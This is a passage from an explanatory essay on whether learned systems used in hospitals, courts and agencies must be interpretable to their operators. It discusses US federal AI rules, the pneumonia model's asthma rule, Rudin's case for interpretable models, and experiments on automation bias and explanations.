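# Conditions for using machine learning in high-stakes institutions, and whether operators must be able to interpret it

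## What institutions ask of a learned system, and what it means to interpret one

Hospitals, courts, banks, welfare offices, aviation regulators and armed forces make high-stakes decisions, in which an error can deprive someone of life, health, liberty, livelihood or a basic service. Each had its own rules for approving tools and justifying decisions long before machine learning. Many now also use learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from hand-written rules. Such a system may estimate how likely a patient is to deteriorate overnight or a borrower is to default. The operator is the person in the institution who uses the output, such as a nurse, judge, loan officer or pilot. The affected person is the one the decision concerns. People disagree about what conditions the system and the institution must meet before anyone relies on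 the output, and most sharply about whether the operator must be able to interpret the system.

To build a learned system, a developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, picks a type of formula with adjustable numbers, and runs an algorithm that changes those numbers until the formula's outputs closely fit the outcomes. A short points score might have five such numbers, while a neural network, which passes its inputs through layers of simple calculations, can have millions that no person chose.

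Institutions already use drugs, instruments, written rules and trained staff, each of which has something in common with a learned system. Drugs are often just as opaque. In the Stanford HAI article *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, said that nobody fully knows how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work; doctors use them because randomised trials showed a benefit. But a tablet has the same contents in every hospital, while a model's accuracy depends on the local patients and on how local staff record their data. A blood-pressure cuff relies on known physics, and a technician can check it against a standard. A written rule has an author, or at least a drafting history, so someone can ask why its threshold was set where it was. Trained staff are perhaps the closest comparison. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*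 that the reasons people give for their decisions are unlikely to describe how their brains reached them. Still, a hospital can question a nurse, retrain them or report them to a licensing board.

Learned systems can also fail in ways that ordinary testing misses. Developers usually split their data at random, fit the model on one part and test it on the other, so the test cases share whatever quirks the training cases had. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes a neural network for X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that had picked up on the word "portable" in the image. The word describes the equipment, not the patient's body. It could predict disease well enough in a hospital that uses portable machines for its sickest patients, but mislead badly in a hospital that uses them differently.

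### Conditions an institution can impose

An institution can demand some things before it admits a learned system and others for as long as the system runs:

- A defined use. The institution writes down which decision the output may inform, and for which people.
- Evidence of performance. Someone measures how often the output is right, preferably against whatever the institution did before.
- External validation, which is a test on data from a place or time other than those the developers used.
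- Monitoring for drift, the loss of accuracy that follows when the world changes, or the way staff record data changes, after developers have finished the model.
- A competent operator with the power to override. Regulators tend to call this human oversight: a named person can understand, question, override or stop the system. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.
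- A named person accountable, who signs for the risk and answers for it later.
- A route of appeal, through which the affected person can get a human to look again and change the decision.
- Interpretability, in one of the senses below.

Interpretability is the only condition that concerns the inside of the model. An institution could in principle meet all the others with a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow.

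In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) traced how the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees US federal agencies, set minimum practices for AI under both the Biden and Trump administrations. They found that both sets of practices originated in a decade of advocacy. For "high-impact" uses, the current practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Operators must learn to interpret the system's output, and European Union law also requires this for high-risk systems. The minimum practices do not require anyone to be able to understand how the model produces that output. Elsewhere, the memorandum encourages agencies to favour more explainable models where possible, but does not require it.

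Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. It reported that some had complied, several had removed the high-impact label from some uses around the time of the deadline, and a few appeared to have missed it. Some of those labels may have been honest mistakes, but the timing raises doubts about why the agencies removed them.

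Agencies have since gained more ways to avoid such requirements. In August the federal personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). In October FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) described a provision that lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its directive, including the bans on particular uses. Human oversight also takes staff. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026), Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said the department no longer had the resources for it. He was speaking of AI agents with minimal privileges on well-monitored networks, so his remark does not automatically apply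 to, say, a decision about someone's benefits. At the same event, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted to keep humans in the loop.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Lipton observed in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, and a decade later *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still called it an ill-defined concept. Specialists also disagree on how to distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability". Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent AI*, use "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it gave a particular output. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, use "interpretability" for insight into patterns in the data and "explainability" for insight into the model's mechanics. They also describe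 interpretability as a requirement that engineers cannot yet measure, which is a problem for any regulator who wants to make it a precondition.

Three abilities are worth keeping apart, whatever one calls them.

One way to interpret a model is to follow the whole of it. Lipton's strict test, simulatability, is whether a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A looser test, decomposability, requires only that each part make sense by itself. An additive model, which draws one curve for each input and sums the results, can pass the looser test but fail the strict one, because a person can inspect the curve for age but can't hold forty curves in mind. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, classifies every simulatable model as decomposable too. Whether a person can follow a model depends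 as much on its size as on its type. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two, and Lipton noted that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

Tracing how a model reached one output is easier than understanding the whole model. A decision tree with a thousand branches is too large for anyone to understand as a whole, but one loan applicant's path through it may consist of eight yes-or-no questions.

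The last ability is knowing when to distrust the output. Lipton argued that someone handing control of a decision to a model cares about which cases it gets right, as well as how many. An operator can learn this from test records without seeing how the model works, for example by reading that an alarm performs poorly on patients with kidney failure. And a person can follow every step of a points-based score without learning that its developers fitted it to data from another country.

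An interpretable model is one simple or structured enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into its output. Rudin adds that no all-purpose definition exists because the useful constraints differ by field. For example, one field may need a model with few terms, while another may need one in which risk only rises with age.

### Explanations produced afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a second method produces afterward. Commonly, this method fits a small, readable model that imitates the black box, either overall or for cases close to the one in question, and uses the small model to explain the black box's output. The small model may not work the way the black box does. Rudin objects that an imitation faithful everywhere would make the original unnecessary, and that an imitation can reproduce nearly every output while relying on different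 inputs. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophical study of opacity in astronomy, calls this kind of account a "how-possibly" explanation, one that describes a way the black box might work.

An approximate explanation may be enough for some purposes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, holds that even approximations can improve a clinician's working understanding of a system and help the clinician justify a decision. Even a faithful explanation, one that describes a model's behaviour accurately, can be of no use to the person reading it, which is why *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) treats faithfulness and understandability as independent.

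Black boxes also differ in why they are opaque. Some are too complex for anyone to follow, and others are secret because their owners sell them. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. Its documentation suggests that people could understand it if the company published it, so publication would solve that problem. Publishing the millions of numbers inside a neural network would have some value, because outsiders could test it, but it would not help a judge understand why the network gave a particular output.

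### A points score, a neural network and three readers

Rudin reproduces a small learned system that estimates the chance that someone will be arrested within three years of release from custody. An algorithm chose the items and the points. A person gets one point for two or more prior arrests, another for a longer arrest record, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The total converts to a risk:

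| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2, which corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. A hypothetical neural network with 300 inputs puts the same person's risk at 71%.

The operator, here a judge, needs to know what the score leaves out. The card shows that the seriousness of the current charge does not affect the score, so the judge can weigh it separately. But the judge cannot tell whether the charge has already raised the network's figure of 71%, and so may count it twice or not at all.

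The affected person needs to check the facts and contest them. If one of the two arrests belongs to someone else with the same name, the score drops to 1 and the risk to 50.0%, and a defence lawyer can show this by hand. If the institution used the network instead, the lawyer would need it to rerun the network on the corrected record. A post-hoc explanation of the network's output might not mention the arrests.

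An auditor asks instead whether about 73 in 100 of the people who scored 2 were in fact arrested, whether errors fall more heavily on one group than another, and whether last year's figures still hold. The card can't be used to answer these questions without outcome records. With those records, the auditor can test the network in the same way as the card, though tracing an error to its cause will be easier with the card.

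Shah distinguishes three types of explanation. Engineers want to know how the model computes, clinicians may want a causal account, and some users want just enough to rely on the model. Shah warns that giving someone the wrong type can make them distrust an accurate model.

### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a hospital's system scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have a dangerous infection, and raises an alarm for 200, including 40 of the infected patients. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is 40 of 200, or 20%. In Shah's example of a sufficient reason to act, nine of the last ten warnings of imminent death were correct, which is a positive predictive value of 90%.

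The two figures trade off against each other. If the hospital raises the threshold so that the system gives only 60 alarms, 24 of them correct, positive predictive value doubles to 40% and sensitivity falls to 48%.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 50 infected and 950 uninfected patients form 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one infected and one uninfected patient. If the infected patient has the higher score in 40,850 of them, the AUC is 0.86. AUC does not depend on the threshold, so a nurse cannot use it to work out how many false alarms a shift will bring.

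Positive predictive value also changes with how common the infection is. Suppose a hospital uses the system at the original threshold, but only 10 in 1,000 of its patients have the infection. If the system still catches 80% of true cases and still raises false alarms for 160 in every 950 uninfected patients, it will catch 8 patients and raise about 167 false alarms. Fewer than 5% of its alarms will be right, even though the model has not changed.

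### Three forms of the claim

In its strong form, the claim that interpretability is a precondition rules out black boxes in high-stakes roles. Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues (2017), in *AI Now 2017 Report*, recommended that core public agencies in criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education stop using them. However, they count unreviewed and unvalidated systems as black boxes, and ask "at a minimum" for public auditing, testing and review, which an agency could provide even for a model that nobody can understand. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) comes closer to the strong form. It argues that high-stakes decisions demand inherently interpretable models and predicts that regulators will move towards favouring them by 2031.

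The conditional form of the interpretability requirement forbids a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin proposed it as a possible mandate for certain high-stakes decisions, along with a milder rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and an additive model reached 0.900. This means the black box correctly ranked about 17 more of every 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case. Whether the two models count as equally accurate depends on how much harm a wrong ranking does and who is harmed.

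Those who deny that operators must be able to interpret a model hold that testing its outcomes suffices. Shah said of medical models that "judicious testing should be enough," but would have the law require a causal explanation wherever a model automatically denies people job interviews, bail, loans or housing. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the arguments in medicine, concluded that the case against black boxes that act on their own is compelling but does not extend to every medical system that lacks an explanation.

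## The pneumonia model and the case for requiring interpretable models

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They rejected the most accurate one, a neural network, because they could not check what it had learned from the records. Supporters of requiring interpretable models often cite that decision, and the original papers support part of what these supporters conclude from it.

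### Predicting who would die

The project aimed to save money by finding patients who could safely take antibiotics at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, wrote that the ideal model would need only a few findings and be simple enough for a doctor to work out on paper. The project's clinicians wanted the death rate among patients labelled low-risk to be no more than about 1%.

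The records covered 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died. For each patient, the researchers had 46 pieces of information that an emergency doctor would typically know, such as age, asthma, blood chemistry and X-ray findings. They built the models on data from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on these patients. For each model, the researchers took the patients it rated most likely to survive, in groups ranging from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, and counted how many had died. At every group size, the eight death rates were within one percentage point of each other. In each model's safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% had died. The neural network had about 600 adjustable numbers and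 the smallest model had ten.

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports a wider gap in a second set of records, which covered 2,287 patients from five medical institutions, including some who had stayed at home. The models had to predict a "dire outcome", meaning death within 30 days, a severe complication or an emergency admission to intensive care. The researchers trained them on up to 1,601 patients and tested them on 686. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.

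| Model | AUC, 1,200 training patients | AUC, 1,601 training patients |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 0.866 | 0.863 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.848 | 0.854 |
| If-then rules | 0.823 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.774 |

Accounts of the case usually compare the neural network's AUC of 0.86 with logistic regression's 0.77. But logistic regression had done much better with fewer patients, and the researchers suspected that the way they had chosen its inputs caused the drop. The final rule set had 35 rules that a doctor could read. Its AUC was only 0.012 below that of the best network, an average of ten networks with about 15,000 weights each, and the difference was not statistically significant.

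Cooper and colleagues nevertheless argued that small gains in accuracy were worth pursuing. The network would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, whereas doctors had sent home 280, and five patients in each group had a dire outcome. They estimated that fewer admissions could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year. But 132 of the 394 had been in hospital, and the estimate assumes they would have done just as well at home.

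### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes why the project rejected the network. Caruana had worked on the original studies. According to this account, the program that learned if-then rules had learned one that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with a history of asthma than for other patients. The 1995 and 1997 papers list asthma among the inputs but do not print the rule.

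The pattern in the data was real. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The paper gives no figures for this. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent some patients with asthma home without the treatment that had kept earlier patients alive.

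In 1997 Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that made this possible. Every patient in their records had been in hospital, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death there would also have a very low risk at home. They could not test this by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, because that would have endangered the sickest.

The network had trained on the same records, with asthma as an input, so the team expected it had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this in several ways, such as removing the asthma patients and retraining the network or dropping asthma as an input. They worried more about similar patterns that nobody had found. If pregnant women also received more intensive care, for example, the network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression instead because, although it had the same asthma flaw,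 a researcher could correct it by changing one weight.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so treating asthma as protective would have improved the model's score. A trial in which doctors acted on the predictions might have shown the harm, but only after exposing patients to it.

Caruana (2017) concluded in a conference talk that even if a model trained on a million patients reaches an AUC of 0.95, a "human expert MUST be able to understand and edit model before use". In the pneumonia case, that expert was a researcher who reviewed the model before any hospital used it. The case supports giving such a reviewer a readable model, but it offers little evidence on whether the emergency doctor, who would have been the operator, also needed to read it.

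### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate score for each input. They also allowed scores for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale on which scores can be added. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve for one input, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for two inputs together, such as age and cancer. If there are no pair terms and every curve is a straight line, the model is logistic regression.

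An algorithm builds the curves from many small decision trees. A tree that uses only age might split patients at 67 and slightly raise the score of the older group. The next tree corrects part of the remaining error, and adding all the age trees together gives a stepped curve for age. This gradual correction is called boosting, and the explainable boosting machine is a widely used version of the method. After fitting the 46 single-input curves, the algorithm ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error they could account for and kept ten, which gave the model 56 terms. The researchers repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients, averaged the results and used the variation to draw error bars.

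A reviewer can see each single-input term as a line graph of the input's effect on risk against its value, and each two-input term as a heat map. The algorithm shifts every term so that it averages zero over the training patients. A positive score therefore means higher risk than the baseline, and a negative score means lower risk.

Consider a 45-year-old with asthma. The baseline and age scores below come from the paper, while the other two scores are invented for illustration.

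| Term | Score |
|---|---|
| Baseline (10% risk) | −2.197 |
| Age 45 | −0.270 |
| Asthma (illustrative) | −0.300 |
| The other 54 terms together (illustrative) | −1.600 |
| Total | −4.367 |

The total converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^4.367), or about 1.3%. A hospital that sends home anyone with a risk below 1.5% would send this patient home.

A reviewer looking at the asthma graph would see the score drop below zero for patients with asthma. Deleting the asthma term raises this patient's predicted risk to 1.7%, and setting it to +0.300 raises the risk to 2.3%. Either change would lead the hospital to admit the patient, and neither requires refitting the other 55 terms.

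The new score has to come from medical judgement, because the records contain no asthma patients who stayed at home. The correction may also be incomplete, because the model has separate terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease that could still reflect part of the same effect.

On the test patients, the additive model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests and 0.849 for boosted trees. The last two are black boxes that combine many decision trees. Caruana and colleagues put the old neural network's AUC about 0.02 above that of logistic regression on these records, which would make it roughly equal to the additive model's.

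By reading the graphs, the researchers also found problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patients had recorded rates in that range. Whoever prepared the data had entered both normal and missing heart rates as zero.

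The same method produces models that are harder to interpret on larger data. A second model, which predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms, each with its own graph. Its AUC was 0.783, against 0.784 for boosted trees. Nobody could realistically inspect every graph, so the researchers listed the terms that contributed most to an individual patient's risk. A doctor could use such a list to understand one prediction, but a reviewer looking for another rule like the asthma one would still have thousands of graphs to check.

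### Rudin's argument

Rudin turned the preference for readable models into a general argument about high-stakes decisions. She begins by objecting that a post-hoc explanation must differ from the black box somewhere. If the explanation matches the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader may not know which cases those are.

An explanation can also be accurate but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected a network's output. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same for one picture of a dog. They showed which parts of the image affected the output but not how the network used them.

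The claim that explanations must be wrong somewhere applies to those that imitate the whole model. Other explanations cover only a single decision. For example, a bank can tell an applicant that the model would have approved the loan if their debt had been $1,000 lower, and check this by running the model again. Rudin objects that such statements may be inadequate, because several different changes might have led to approval and the bank doesn't know which would be easiest for the applicant.

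An institution may not need the black box. Suppose the best available model is wrong in 10% of cases, and the institution would accept any model that is wrong in no more than 11%. Many different models may meet that standard. Researchers call them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set contains every model f for which error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε, where ε is the margin the institution accepts. Rudin argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a model simple enough to read. She sees this as a reason to expect such models in many fields, but does not claim that one always exists.

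The pneumonia studies fit this description. In 2005 five of the ten other models, including the readable rules, were not significantly worse than the best network. But models with similar accuracy can be wrong about different patients. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues compared the errors of five models among the 60% of patients each rated safest. Between them, the models had predicted survival for 144 patients who died. All five models made this error for only 33 of those patients, and just one model made it for 58. Rudin considers this variety useful because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them without giving up accuracy, but their choice also affects which patients the hospital misjudges.

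Finding a simple model can be difficult even if one exists. One approach is to search for the set of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ set at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule sets is enormous, so searching them requires specialised algorithms. One such algorithm found three rules that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

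Simple models often exist but are hard to find, so Rudin wants the organisations that sell black boxes to search for them. To make them do so, she proposes a mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, "no black box should be deployed" if there is "an interpretable model with the same level of performance". She acknowledges that applying this rule too broadly might discourage companies from developing useful systems.

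"The same level of performance" is difficult to establish. The 2005 test set contained only 79 dire outcomes, too few to show whether the network's lead of 0.012 over the rules was real. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues calculated that a future study would need, on average, about 450,000 patients to distinguish the error rate of logistic regression from that of one of the other models. A regulator would therefore have to choose an acceptable margin and decide whom to favor when the evidence is inconclusive. Rudin's proposal puts the burden of proof on the seller but doesn't set a margin.

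Comparing models by their AUC on these records can also be misleading. Correcting the asthma term would probably lower a model's AUC slightly, because the asthma patients in the test group did die less often. A regulator who looked only at AUC might then conclude that the uncorrected black box was better.

### The accuracy cost on tables of data

Rudin's claim about accuracy mainly concerns tables in which each column already has a clear meaning, such as age or income. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well once such data has been carefully prepared. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's group submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

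Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Larger gains came from reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

More recent comparisons give mixed results. *XNNTab* (2025) tested black boxes and interpretable models on seven tabular datasets. It scored them with macro F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each class and averages the results across classes; a perfect score is 1. The best black box beat the better of two familiar interpretable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, on all seven datasets. The gap was between 0.015 and 0.04 on four datasets, just over 0.04 on a fifth, and 0.098 and 0.190 on the other two.

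XNNTab, a neural network with an added component meant to make its internal features readable, came much closer to the black boxes. It narrowly beat all of them on one table and trailed XGBoost, a boosted-tree method, by between 0.004 and 0.064 on the other six. Its developers classify it as fully interpretable. Whether a regulator agreed would matter a great deal under Rudin's rule, because the loss of accuracy from using an interpretable model looks much smaller if XNNTab counts as one.

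*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on several inputs in combination. For example, a drug might be dangerous only for older patients who have kidney disease and take a second drug. A model limited to pairs of inputs can't fully represent that. The same paper finds that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, and that boosted trees generally do better than deep neural networks on such data. So for a table of loan applicants, an interpretable model should usually be compared with a collection of trees.

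Letting a model combine even two variables at a time can make it much more accurate. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine on bike-rental data, and its typical error fell from 99.8 to 49.4 when it could use pairs of variables. But Koike argues that the resulting graphs are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they know about the field. Koike's alternative uses 15 smooth shapes, each with a single peak or valley. Its AUC on diabetes data was 0.824, against 0.831 for the boosting machine with pairs. Its error was 27% higher on house prices and 34% higher on bike rentals.

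An institution that wants interpretability may therefore lose accuracy twice, first by replacing a black box with an additive model and then by simplifying that model until people can read it. Whether the first loss is small depends partly on how much of the second the institution will accept.

These drawbacks are hard to predict from a description of the data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. For predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short equations tended to lead, and features of the table helped predict how the methods ranked. The ranking was less predictable for sorting cases into categories, such as default or no default. Methods that searched for especially compact models took significantly longer to train. A bank would have to try several methods on its own loan data to measure these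 drawbacks.

Published comparisons need some caution too. Rudin warns that researchers tend to tune their own method carefully and neglect the methods they compare it with, which can make black boxes look better than they are. People who invent interpretable models, including Koike and the developers of XNNTab, have the same incentive.

### Images, sound and text

Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech, where deep neural networks have made major gains. Unlike a column in a medical table, a single pixel means nothing on its own, so a radiologist would learn nothing from an additive model's curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray. Similarly, the word "pneumonia" in a doctor's note means the opposite after "no evidence of", so scoring each word separately would miss the negation.

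Rudin's answer is to build a different kind of interpretability into the network. She describes a bird classifier that compares parts of a new photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head or throat of a particular sparrow. It adds up the similarities to choose a species, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from, though harder to train.

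That is a weaker form of interpretability than an additive model offers. A birdwatcher can see that the network matched one throat to another, but can't tell whether colour, texture or background produced the match, because a neural network still computes the similarity. If a hospital were choosing an X-ray system, how Rudin's rule applied would depend heavily on whether this partial view was enough to call the model interpretable.

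### Associations and causes

A readable model shows which patterns it uses, but not why they appear in the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that their graphs show correlations, and that a graph can change when researchers add or remove other inputs and refit the model. The age graph, for example, rises suddenly at 67, which might be due to retirement, a change of insurance, another variable or chance. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents another readable additive method, similarly notes that its rules may reflect bias, measurement errors or how the sample was collected.

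The asthma rule looked wrong only to people who knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Other studies suggest that this judgement can be difficult. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which pooled studies of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that hospital patients with asthma had 0.73 times the odds of death of those without it. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* found that, among people with severe sepsis, stable asthma was associated with a 35% lower rate of death within 28 days, while patients having an acute asthma attack had about four times the odds of dying in intensive care, though with a wide margin of error.

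The pneumonia records marked asthma only as present or absent, so one term covered both kinds of patient. A reviewer who saw that the term was negative would need to know how the patients were treated, how severe their asthma was and how they came to be in the data before deciding what to change. Deleting the term would be a mistake if patients with asthma also had a lower risk at home.

The original team also missed things in models it could read. It had if-then rules and logistic regression in the 1990s, but nobody recognised the possible problems with chronic lung disease and chest pain until Caruana and colleagues plotted them about twenty years later. Better graphs helped, and so did knowing from the asthma case what to look for.

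A doctor could also have found the flaw without looking inside any model. In 1995 Ambrosino and colleagues warned that their records covered only hospital patients, and that low-risk patients might be more likely to die if they stayed at home. After reading that warning, the doctor could have asked which patients received the most intensive treatment and identified those with asthma.

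## Experiments on whether explanations help the people who use a model

The researchers who worried about the asthma rule knew medicine, had time to study the model and were looking for mistakes. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room doesn't have that time and may not be looking for mistakes. If requiring operators to interpret a model is meant to improve safety, operators who can see its reasons should catch more of its errors. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same predictions with and without the reasons.

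### Pricing flats with a visible or hidden model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats with help from a linear regression, one of the most readable kinds of learned model. The simplest version used only two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

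The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw either the two-input version or an eight-input version, with the weights either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. With one exception, the versions gave the same rounded prediction for every flat, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. For each flat, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

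People who saw the model's two weights were the best at guessing its output, so they understood it. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-input version with its weights hidden. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary flats, where people with a model did better than people without one but worse than the model alone.

The researchers also included two flats that the model overpriced. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't. The other flat had one bedroom and two bathrooms. People with a model estimated its price less accurately than people without one, and visible weights made their estimates even worse. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a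 tenth, gave similar results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat. Someone checking whether the model had added 3 × $350,000 correctly might not question why a one-bedroom flat had three bathrooms.

### Can a person and a model do better together?

Other experiments had reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in most of these experiments the model was far better at the task than the people. Explanations brought people closer to the model's accuracy, but using the model alone would have been more accurate still.

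| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing income bracket (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Pricing homes (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people online. Some judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and the model was right for 84% of the reviews. Others answered logic questions from a law school entrance test, and the model was right for 65% of the questions. Participants judging reviews earned an extra bonus for exceeding 90% accuracy, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

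One group worked without the model. Another saw the model's answer and its confidence in that answer, given as a percentage. The remaining groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

On the beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right, the model got 84%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence got 89%. On all three tasks, people who saw this information did better than either people alone or the model alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy on any task, and on the beer reviews people who saw highlighted words got 88%. Explanations made people more accurate when the model was right but, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Book reviews were an exception, possibly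 because most people found the model's mistakes there easy to spot.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible.

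Each clinician first saw two cases without a model and then six with one. Three of the six came with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions. Without a model, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points.

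| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model reduced clinicians' accuracy much more than the standard model improved it. Explanations appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they might have done nothing or might have recovered more than half of the loss. Even with explanations, clinicians were clearly less accurate with the biased model than with no model.

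This is automation bias, and specialists show it too. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of the European Society of Radiology, cites studies in which wrong AI output led radiologists to wrong decisions about mammograms, lung nodules and chest X-rays. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said explanations did so little because "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating" as well as the explanation itself.

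### How a saliency map is computed

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common type of explanation in medical imaging is the saliency map, a highlighted image like the one in Rudin's husky example.

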